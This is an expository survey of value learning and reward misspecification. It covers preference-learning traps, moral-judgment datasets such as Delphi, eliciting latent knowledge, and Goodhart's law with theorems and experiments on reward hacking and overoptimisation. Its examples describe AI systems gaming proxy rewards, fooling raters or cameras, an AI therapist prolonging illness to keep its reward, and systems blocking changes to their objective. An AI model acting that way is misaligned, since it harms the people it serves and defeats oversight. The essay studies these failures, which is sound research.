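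An environment with three states shows how much the difference can matter. An agent spends most of its time in a waiting state, which gives no reward. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching a preparatory step, which gives a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to waiting.

When M = 20 and ε = 1/15, an agent that always moves on spends an average of 15 rounds waiting, plus one round on the step and one at the goal. It earns 19 every 17 rounds on average, or about 1.12 a round, which is the best possible.

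Now a rater compares single moves from the same starting state. The rater knows where each move leads and so judges the new state by its value, which combines its own reward with the rewards likely to follow. Standard reward learning interprets the choice as a judgment of the state's own reward. Marklund and colleagues proved that with enough such comparisons, the learned reward equals the value, apart from a constant:

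| State | True reward | Learned reward (waiting set to 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 |
| Preparatory step | −1 | 16.8 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.9 |

Staying on the step now earns a learned reward of 16.8 every round, while the cycle through the goal earns about 2.1. The trained agent stays on the step forever, and its true reward is −1 a round, the lowest average any policy can have. Their Theorem 3 proves the same result for every ε between 0 and 1, provided that M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is only about 1.08 here.

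When raters compare longer stretches of behaviour, the learned reward mixes reward and value, but even a small share of value can be enough to trap the agent. With the waiting state at 0 and the goal at its correct 20, any learned reward above 1.25 for the step keeps the agent there. Marklund and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2018 experiment on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. An agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

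The trap depends on a goal that the agent can rarely reach and a step that it can repeat freely. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has little opportunity to repeat a step, so the result matters more for agents that work over long periods. Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. It learns from professional transcripts that getting a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute is good. It then keeps asking for one-minute efforts, because a cured patient would leave and the reward would stop.

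### Direct attempts to label morality

Comparisons of chatbot answers record moral values only indirectly. Around 2020, two groups of researchers collected moral judgments themselves as labels.

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. Crowdworkers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain wrote most of the scenarios, other workers relabelled them, and the researchers discarded those on which people disagreed. The researchers also took longer stories from a Reddit forum where users vote on who was in the wrong, keeping only those with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. For well-being, workers ranked pairs of events by pleasantness, and models learned to score each event using the same pairwise loss that is used to train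 reward models.

The best model of the time averaged 71.0% on the ordinary test. It averaged 47.9% on a harder test designed to keep models from relying on superficial cues, where guessing would have given 24.2%. The learned scores for well-being had obvious faults. One model gave 0.2 to "My cup is half full" and −1.7 to the same cup described as half empty, and it rated winning $100,000 above winning $101,000.

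Discarding the disputed cases gave the test clear answers but removed the cases where people most need to know that they disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues checked whether they could use a model's uncertainty to separate about 1,000 contentious stories from clear ones. Given one of each, the best model was more uncertain about the contentious story only 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

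*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments, including some from ETHICS. Delphi classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On examples held back from training, it matched the raters' labels 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. Its public website received more than four million queries. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi classed spending $15 million on one's children's Christmas presents as okay and spending $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors also got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, and within days the website carried a disclaimer.

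Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) made the broadest criticism in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*. They argued that a model with a low loss on such data can at best reproduce a poll of the labelers, taken when they labeled the data. Ethics, in their view, develops through debate and dissent, and an average of existing opinions cannot replace that. Jiang and colleagues had presented Delphi as a description of what people judge, but Talat and colleagues replied that the answer "you shouldn't" is a prescription. They also found different kinds of judgment under the same label. Delphi gave that answer for drinking coffee both if one is Mormon and if one is pregnant, although the first reason is religious and the second is medical.

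The objection to averaging is strong against a system that gives verdicts, but weaker when the predicted judgments are one input among several. Later work has mostly moved toward this second use. Other researchers have used Delphi's predictions to steer agents in text-based games and to help detect unsafe dialogue. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues acknowledge in a journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), that their raters were mostly educated white Americans and that Delphi shares its raters' prejudices. They propose correcting learned judgments with explicit principles, following the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that principles and particular judgments should each be open to revision in light of the other.

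The journal version also reports 79.5% for GPT-4 on Delphi's test. Delphi was trained on labels from the same sources as the test, so part of its lead reflects familiarity with those raters and their phrasing. A newer model may also do better on a moral test simply because it understands the stories better. *Safetywashing* (2024) reports that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate with general capability across dozens of models.

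### How much better labels can do

Defenders of learning from people can accept these results but blame how engineers collect and interpret labels. The simplest remedy is to collect more labels, which averages out random error. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Filtering the data generally made the reward model less accurate, and leaving out the less reliable labellers did not help, so imperfect labels were still useful in that project. The defence also has theoretical support, since Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model usually still ranks answers by average utility if hidden context adds independent variation of the same kind to every answer.

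Richer feedback helps the users of answers A and B, but more data does not, because the split stays at 60 to 40 however many of them respond. If each user instead rated the answers on a numerical scale in proportion to their gains, the averages would be 0.6 and 1.2, and a model fitted to the ratings by least squares would recover them. But people use scales differently and can exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving full weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. For work that raters see only in part, Lang and colleagues suggest combining many easily collected judgments with a smaller number that take more effort and are made with full information.

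Engineers can also build reward models that account for disagreement among raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of possible scores for each answer, with a wide range where raters would disagree. They tested these models on data that pooled helpfulness and harmlessness judgments. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25.1% of the time. Scoring each answer by the low end of its range reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

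A system that knows something about its users can give different groups different answers. In the example of A and B, giving each group its preferred answer would raise the average gain to 1.8. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed an algorithm that achieves the optimal bound of Gölz and colleagues within every group listed in advance, even when the groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The bound does not cover unlisted groups, and it adds little to the original guarantee if group membership is unrelated to what people want.

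Modelling what raters believe has had some success on a very small scale. Lang and colleagues built the rater's beliefs into reward learning in four versions of their installation examples. The standard method failed in all four, and the adapted method found the best policy in three, though in one of these by luck. They supplied the beliefs exactly, which nobody could do for a real rater. Even exact beliefs may not be enough, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. The ratings determine only an average over the two cases, and more comparisons between such logs would not reveal how much the user minds the suppression.

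## Predicting human judgments and locating the values behind them

Even if engineers solved every problem with labels, a model that predicted exactly what a person would choose, say or approve of in any situation would not isolate the person's values. Its predictions would also reflect the person's habits, mistakes and false beliefs. To serve the person, a machine would need a way to determine which parts of the behaviour to support and which to correct.

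### Many values fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning attempts to infer someone's reward function from their behaviour. Its methods usually assume that people either always pick the best option or make random errors, as in the Bradley–Terry model. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what a machine could infer without such an assumption.

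They describe a person as a pair. The reward function R represents what the person values, and the planner p is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. All the person's rationality and biases belong to the planner. The machine already knows the person's policy π perfectly, so it learns nothing more by watching, and it looks for pairs that satisfy

p(R) = π

A woman buys fruit instead of biscuits at the shop, but eats a biscuit at home whenever somebody leaves one in front of her. Most people would say she values her health and sometimes gives in to temptation. The first row of the table gives that explanation, but the explanations in the other rows predict the same behaviour.

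| What she values | How she decides | What a machine serving those values would do |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit scores 1, biscuits 0 | Picks the higher score at the shop, gives in to temptation at home | Keep biscuits out of her sight |
| Everything scores 0 | Follows a fixed habit and ignores the scores | Nothing in particular |
| Whatever she does in each place scores 1, anything else 0 | Picks the highest score | Help her carry on as before |
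| Whatever she does in each place scores −1, anything else 0 | Picks the lowest score | Steer her to biscuits at the shop and fruit at home |
| Fruit scores −1, biscuits 0 | Reverses the sign of every score, then decides as in the first row | Keep fruit away from her |

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces that policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Asking people what they want does not help, because their answers are also behaviour. If a woman who keeps eating biscuits says she wants to give them up, both the eating and the statement could be habits that do not reflect what she wants.

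When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. For any pair that fits, applying p to R is a short step that produces the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. A short program can also build each pair in the table's three middle rows from the policy, so those pairs are close to that minimum. The last row needs only two extra minus signs, so a sensible reward function and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

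They argue, but do not prove, that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the three middle ones. It has to state the size of every bias and how that size varies. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The reasonable explanation also depends on judgments that behaviour does not settle. When psychologists asked people which answer to Allais's problem was rational, people disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

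The result depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one that expresses the reasonable pair in a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann require only a language that can express, in a few steps, operations such as changing a sign or finding a maximum, as ordinary languages can.

Machines may still be able to learn values. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and weaknesses, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. One could be that people usually mean what they say. Another is that errors are random, which is often false because many human errors are systematic. The theorem shows that designers have to get such assumptions from somewhere, but it does not show which explanation a real training method would favour. A network trained on a great deal of human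 writing might learn to explain people much as people explain each other.

### A concept of values inside a world model

John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) describes how ordinary training might produce a system that pursues human values without any special research effort. Wentworth imagines a model that simulates every molecule of some human beings. The model can predict anything they will do, and it contains all the information about their values that their bodies contain. But nobody could use it to promote their values without knowing which patterns among the molecules make up those values. He concludes that the hard part is pointing to values within a model, since any sufficiently good model of the world will contain them.

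A molecular simulation of a forest likewise has no part labelled "tree". Yet researchers have found that many neural networks represent a tree simply, as the activity of one neuron or a particular combination of a few. Wentworth argues that this is because "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about something that matters far away from it. The exact position of each molecule in a trunk makes no detectable difference a mile away, but the presence of the tree may. A network with limited capacity predicts better if it keeps the summary and drops the rest, so different networks, and human brains, should arrive at similar concepts.

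Wentworth thought "human" is a natural abstraction too, and that humans have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. He estimated about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would have a simple representation of human values.

Next, developers train the system on data about what people want. Any such dataset is a proxy, because it records the results of a procedure for collecting judgments. A network that fits the data perfectly has learned the procedure, including its faults. Wentworth hopes the network will instead use its existing concept of human values as a proxy for the data, because that is an easy way to predict most of the labels.

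This works only if the labels are good enough to indicate that they concern values, but too poor to show how the developers collected them. Suppose that 10% of the labels conflict with what people value because raters approve of any confident answer. A network that relies on its concept of values and allows for 10% errors has an average loss of 0.33 per label. A network that models the raters, including their approval of confident answers, can bring the loss close to zero. If the training method favours simple solutions, and the extra complexity of the rater model counts as much as 1,000 units of total loss, the concept of values does better for about the first 3,000 labels, after which the rater model does better.

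Wentworth admitted that the window might not exist. He expected most objectives people use to be so poor that a little data would expose the difference. Developers could try many objectives and keep the systems that seemed to do what they wanted, but this would also select for systems that only seemed to. He put the chance of success at 10–20% given a simple representation of values, which gave the whole path about a 10% chance in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

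A reader's objection shows why the window may be so narrow. A system that predicts people well will have a concept of what people say about their values, and probably several, for different groups. If the labels record what people say, one of these concepts is likely to fit them better than the values themselves. The network in the example would then already contain most of what it needs to model the raters. If the extra complexity fell from 1,000 units to 10, the concept of values would lose its advantage after about 30 labels. Wentworth agreed and said this was why he expected the path to fail even if natural abstractions exist.

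Some later reviewers doubted that "human values" names a single concept. In a review of *Alignment By Default*, Steven Byrnes compared labelling to pointing at two power outlets to show someone who doesn't speak your language what you mean. They will think of power outlets, not of places to keep a screwdriver away from, because the first concept is more prominent. Byrnes thought that "human values" could mean at least two things. It could mean what an ideal philosopher would conclude after long reflection, which he said he would not recognise even from ten examples. It could also mean whatever people mean by the phrase. A model trained on language would certainly learn this second meaning, but Byrnes considered it a mess of contradictions and expected a machine that maximised it to produce a lot of performative virtue. Another reviewer, Vanessa Kosoy, restated the useful part of the argument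 as the claim that learning from plentiful unlabelled data can reduce the number of labels needed to learn values. Some labels are still needed, and the designers still need some account of how the labels relate to values.

Wentworth has since narrowed his claim. He is confident that the inputs to human values are natural abstractions, because people care about things such as trees, cars and other people, not random collections of atoms. He is much less sure about values themselves, which differ more between cultures than the concept of a tree does. He later said that the 70% referred to the inputs, and raised it to at least 85%, although the post gives the figure for "a simple embedding of human values". The revision matters because a system could share all our concepts of things and still rank them differently.

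In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth gave a 10–20% chance that natural abstraction basically fails, and he thought nearly every technical approach to alignment would then fail too. Yudkowsky replied that he would not be surprised to find human-like concepts of electrons inside an AI. He expected far less overlap for concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings, such as "easy to understand", and he counted human values among these. A system that tries to predict people does seem to need such concepts, whatever its own workings are like, but it need not use them to guide its own choices. The two men disagreed less on this point than the title suggests, since Wentworth did not expect current training methods to point an AI reliably at any target its builders intended.

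Wentworth also argues, in *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), that goodness and human values are different concepts, based on how people use the words and where the concepts come from. If he is right, raters who correctly label answers as "good" may still not be identifying what people value.

### Reporting the truth or predicting belief

The choice between values and what people say about them has a counterpart in matters of fact. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's many devices, and a camera films the room. The system's predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out a sequence whose video they would rate highly.

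Some action sequences produce a video of a safe diamond by replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering in some form, or it could not predict the video correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers would train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answers, and hope that it also answered truthfully in harder ones.

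Two very different reporters would have the same loss in training. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal representation into human terms. If the predictor keeps a record of what is at each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing only the actions and the predicted video. In simple situations people believe the truth, so the two reporters give the same answers. If the camera shows a convincing fake and the question is whether the diamond is there, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

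Mistaken labels give the simulator a lower loss than the translator. If each reporter assigns 99% probability to its preferred answer, both have a loss of 0.01 on a correct label. When a label records a human mistake, the translator's loss rises to 4.61, while the simulator's stays at 0.01. More labels of the same kind would make the problem worse, as in Wentworth's example.

Christiano and colleagues considered a series of training changes and looked for a case where each would fail. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* later did the same for outside proposals, including the one in the last row.

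| Change to the training | Case in which it still fails |
|---|---|
| A person operates the vault, tries to fool other people and supplies the labels | The reporter reasons as well as anyone could with human concepts, but misses tampering that depends on physics no human understands |
| AI assistants teach the labellers more about the world | The predictor learns things that the assistants could explain only at much greater cost |
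| Penalise complicated reporters | The predictor is so large that translating it takes more than simulating a person |
| Penalise slow reporters | Simulating a person's reasoning takes little computation in the training cases |
| Reward answers that are hard to predict | The simulator uses the predictor's internal state to choose at random among situations that fit the video |

Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing slow reporters more promising than penalizing complicated ones. The predictor has already computed what happens in the room, so a translator can look up the result, while a simulator has to draw inferences from the video. With enough hard cases in the training data, the translator might be faster, but they could not show how to guarantee this.

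They deliberately set a strict standard, rejecting any method that failed in even one plausible case. They usually assumed that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them. Their counterexamples show that low loss does not guarantee a truthful reporter, but they give little evidence of how often training would produce the other kind. The example is also easy, because everyone agrees on what it means for a diamond to be in a room. Asking whether an outcome is good raises the same worry about the two kinds of reporter, but people agree less on what a truthful answer would be.

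### Whether language models have solved the problem

By 2023, chatbots were giving sensible answers to many moral questions. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) argued that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, should therefore consider alignment easier than they had thought.

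Barnett distinguished between understanding human values, identifying them, and caring about them. A system understands human values if it has an accurate internal picture of them. Designers have solved value identification if they have an explicit function they can use to evaluate how good any outcome is. A system cares about human values if it acts to promote them. A system might understand values but lie about them or stay silent, so its understanding alone does not give designers such a function. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, answered openly when people asked it to tell good outcomes from bad ones. Barnett thought that its judgment was close to an average person's, and that developers would soon be able to use a successor as an adequate "human value function". He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected advanced AI to misunderstand them.

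He had good evidence that MIRI's researchers once treated identifying human values as a hard problem in its own right. Yudkowsky had written that a machine might grant a wish to get one's mother out of a burning building without keeping her unharmed. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares used the story of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods a room because its instruction to fill a cauldron leaves out everything else Mickey cares about. A current language model would recognise the flood as a bad outcome and could say so before the broom started. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that the two of them had not expected AI to understand language so well so early.

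Yudkowsky replied that he had never since 1996 thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what humans will approve of. The complexity of human wishes mattered to his argument because designers have to get them into the system's preferences by methods he considered unreliable, and a complicated target leaves more room for error. A system can have an accurate model of human values without that model affecting its goals. He had drawn a similar distinction in his dispute with Hibbard over smiley-faces.

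One commenter suggested that the two sides disagreed about how much designers still have to specify. If human values are complicated, training would need great luck to produce a system that has them, but with a language model available, the instruction can be as short as "call GPT and ask it what is good." Barnett accepted this as a reasonable summary of his position. A critic answered that "dial a random phone number and ask" is equally short, and nobody thinks that it solves alignment. The comparison is unfair in some respects, because a stranger on the telephone is slow and knows little about the decision, while a language model built into the system could have all the system's information. But the critic was right that having a good adviser does not make a system follow the advice.

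Another reply accepted that better models make human values easier to point to, but added that they make everything else easier to point to. Training tends to produce the simplest goal that does well on the data, so the result depends on how simple the intended goal is compared with rivals such as "whatever the raters will approve of". The same objection applies to Wentworth's window, and Barnett's evidence does not resolve it, because a model that had learned either goal could give the same good answers to ordinary questions.

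Barnett seems right that designers no longer need to write down human values or collect a label for every kind of case. The function he describes is far better than Hibbard's happiness detector. But people have checked its answers mainly where they can judge for themselves. It could still give the same wrong answer as a person who had seen a misleading video, and it might not remain accurate once a capable system searched for outcomes that the function scores highly. Barnett asked only for the judgment of an ordinary human, while some of his critics wanted a standard that would stay reliable during such a search.

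### Evidence on stated and enacted values

Several participants asked how anyone could distinguish a model that cares about values from one that only predicts them. One pointed out that critics confidently said GPT-4 was merely predicting preferences, without evidence about the model's motivations. Another thought that current models do care about users' preferences in some sense, and that the main question was whether a more powerful system would still care in new situations or when people tried to manipulate it.

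*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the values that ten language models and 47 people state with the choices they make, using a standard questionnaire about ten basic values and scenarios that called for a decision. On average, the models and the people ranked the values in much the same order, although the people differed from each other far more than the models did. In both groups, the values participants endorsed only weakly matched those expressed in their decisions.

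This supports the claim that knowing about values differs from acting on them. It is poor evidence that models lack values, since the same test would show that people lack them too. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies here. If a model endorses honesty and then misleads someone, it may place little weight on honesty, or it may value honesty but fail to notice that the situation calls for it. We cannot tell which from its choices alone, and the two faults would need different remedies.

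*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tested whether models act on their stated values when they reason before acting. In 4,941 scenarios across five domains, the researchers asked models to state their values, reason about the situation and then write what they would say. Both commercial and open models wrote dialogue that departed from their stated values, even when they had reasoned explicitly first.

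The researchers then added a group of AI agents to check the work against the stated values. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue improved it more reliably than intervening in the reasoning beforehand. This result gives some support to each side of the Barnett dispute. Models could recognise and repair departures from a stated value, so their judgments were good enough to use as an outside check. But the same kind of knowledge had not been enough to keep those departures out of the original dialogue.

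## What happens when an imperfect measure is optimised

Even a function as good as the one Barnett described could fail once a system searches for whatever the function scores highest. This would be another case of Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. The amount of harm depends on the kind of error in the measure and how hard the system optimises it.

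### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. The basketball example in the table comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), and the other three examples come from the 2018 paper.

| Form | How the measure fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors | A coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets some tall players who play badly |
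| Extremal | The highest scores lie outside the range where the measure was accurate | A wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for |
| Causal | Acting on the measure does nothing for the goal, or breaks the link between them | A teacher raises grades by altering the records |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the measure | People breed cobras to collect a reward for dead ones |

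Regressional error affects every inexact measure, but by itself it is fairly mild. If answer quality and scoring errors are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, an answer that scores 4 points above average is about 2 points better than average, and error accounts for the other 2. The score exaggerates the improvement, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. Optimisation makes answers worse only if one of the other mechanisms is also at work or the errors follow a different pattern.

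### Why almost every proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimise a proxy. They call a proxy hackable if some change of policy would raise expected proxy reward but lower expected true reward. Designers could optimise an unhackable proxy by any method, for as long as they liked, without lowering expected true reward.

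"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone, this proxy is unhackable, because any plan with a higher proxy score cleans at least one more rewarded room, which makes up for a dirty kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. A proxy can also be hackable if it ignores differences in value. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3, a proxy that gives each of them 1 scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although the kitchen is worth more.

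Even the first proxy fails once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the kitchen has a proxy score of 0 and a true score of 1. A robot that only tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic has an expected score of 0.5 on both. Switching from the kitchen to the coin toss therefore raises the proxy score but halves the true score.

Skalse and colleagues proved that when every stochastic policy is available, there is always a change of policy that raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, except in two degenerate cases. In one, the proxy or the true reward is the same for every policy. In the other, the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, so it doesn't simplify that ranking.

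The reason is that expected reward is linear. It is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. If each policy is a point on a map of these frequencies, the true reward and the proxy are two evenly sloping hillsides over the map. Unless they slope in exactly the same direction, a short step somewhere raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Stochastic policies fill the map, so there is always a policy at the end of that step. This remains true if we consider only policies that nearly maximise the proxy, because they still fill a small region of the map.

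When the set of policies is finite, it may not contain any two where switching from one to the other raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set containing at least two policies that behave differently, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. However, their proof constructs this proxy from the true reward, which designers do not have.

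*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restricts the set of policies much further, to just the starting policy and the policy that is best according to a corrected proxy. Under the paper's assumptions, the corrected proxy is unhackable for this pair. Fully optimising it therefore does not leave the designers worse off than when they started, though an intermediate policy might.

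Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. A dishwashing robot's reward counts as hackable if some policy would neglect the dishes and solve climate change, even though nobody needs to worry that training will find that policy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive. It argues that a useful definition should separate reasonable proxies from unrelated rewards and count a case as hacking only if the true reward falls below some threshold. The theorem shows that designers cannot expect a guarantee covering every policy, but it does not predict that any particular training run will go wrong.

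### Leaving out something people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, found conditions under which optimisation is certain to go wrong eventually. In their example, a system that recommends content affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designers value the sum of all four but reward only the first two, which are easier to measure. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100.

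The table follows one possible course of optimisation, with starting values chosen for illustration and no amount allowed below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, raising revenue and engagement by 4 points each lowers diversity and well-being by 2 points each. Raising revenue and engagement by the last 2.1 points each lowers diversity and well-being by 5 points each. The proxy score rises throughout, so someone who watched only that score would not notice when the true value began to fall.

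Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the loss can exceed any limit if three conditions hold. First, the proxy stays fixed and omits at least one thing that people value. Second, moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad, as happens, for instance, when more of any one good thing brings less and less benefit for the resources it takes. Third, at least one omitted quantity can fall very low. In the table, the floor at zero limits the damage.

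One remedy for an imperfect proxy is to have the system leave everything the proxy omits exactly as it was. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but the system would have to avoid affecting a large and partly unknown set of things. Another remedy is for people to keep replacing the proxy with one that rewards whatever matters most at the time. This works if the system wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how often people intervene, and does not stop them from changing its objective.

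### Measuring overoptimisation

Researchers had often seen overoptimisation against reward models, but measuring it took more human judgments than they could afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

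They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other method was reinforcement learning. For both, they measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score first rose and later fell, and two formulas fitted it well:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − bd)

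reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.1 for best-of-n, the gold score is 0.9 at d = 1, peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, and returns to zero at d = 10. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues tested up to 60,000 answers, or a d of about 3.2. They had chosen the formula using tests with at most 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results of the larger test.

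The reinforcement learning curve falls more gradually. Whatever the constants, best-of-n loses all its gains at twice the distance at which it peaks, and reinforcement learning loses them at about 2.7 times its peak distance. But distances are not directly comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence to achieve the same improvement.

Regressional error that follows a bell curve cannot explain why the gold score falls. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal error. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the proxy's training data, so the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any in that data.

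Larger proxy models and more labelled comparisons reduced the problem, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. This result comes from only two model sizes.

The KL penalty in RLHF is meant to keep the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate. In these experiments, the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping the run early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

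They also used the formula to estimate the benefit of collecting new labels during training. If developers split the same total distance into k equal stages and fit a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by b × d × ln k. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same across stages, and it cannot hold for very large k.

These 2022 experiments used the gold model in place of people, so the results leave out any gap between what people choose and what they value. Gao and colleagues also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for policies that could.

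### Rare but enormous errors

Whether a KL penalty can protect against reward errors depends on how often very large errors occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. A bell curve, for example, is light-tailed.

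"Catastrophic Goodhart" (Kwa et al., 2024) proves that when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original policy and gaining no true value. Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the original, but very occasionally it gives an answer that the reward model enormously overrates.

Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³. Errors above a million then occur once in 10^18 answers. A policy that produces such an answer once in 100,000 raises its average reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003. If the errors instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising their average by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50. The penalty therefore strongly discourages large rewards when errors follow a bell curve, but has almost no effect in the first case.

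El-Mhamdi and Hoang's *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion without the penalty. Selecting high scores does little harm when the measure's errors follow a bell curve, but when they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's distribution, higher scores are associated with worse results among the top-scoring options.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that relaxing the KL penalty raises the expected true value without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit. To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. Using the best text they found in 1% of answers would have increased the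 KL divergence by about 13 and the average reward by less than 0.03. They could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and they expect that future sources of reward may well have heavier tails.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, who saw the gold score fall even though reward models appear to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because the errors depend on the quality of the answer. For example, a reward model might score very good and very bad answers exactly but make large errors about middling ones, equally often in both directions. Its errors would average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores would still go almost entirely to middling answers that it overrates, so selecting for higher and higher scores would not lead to excellent answers. A reward model can be unbiased and light-tailed and still be a poor target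 for optimisation.

### When a small error is catastrophic

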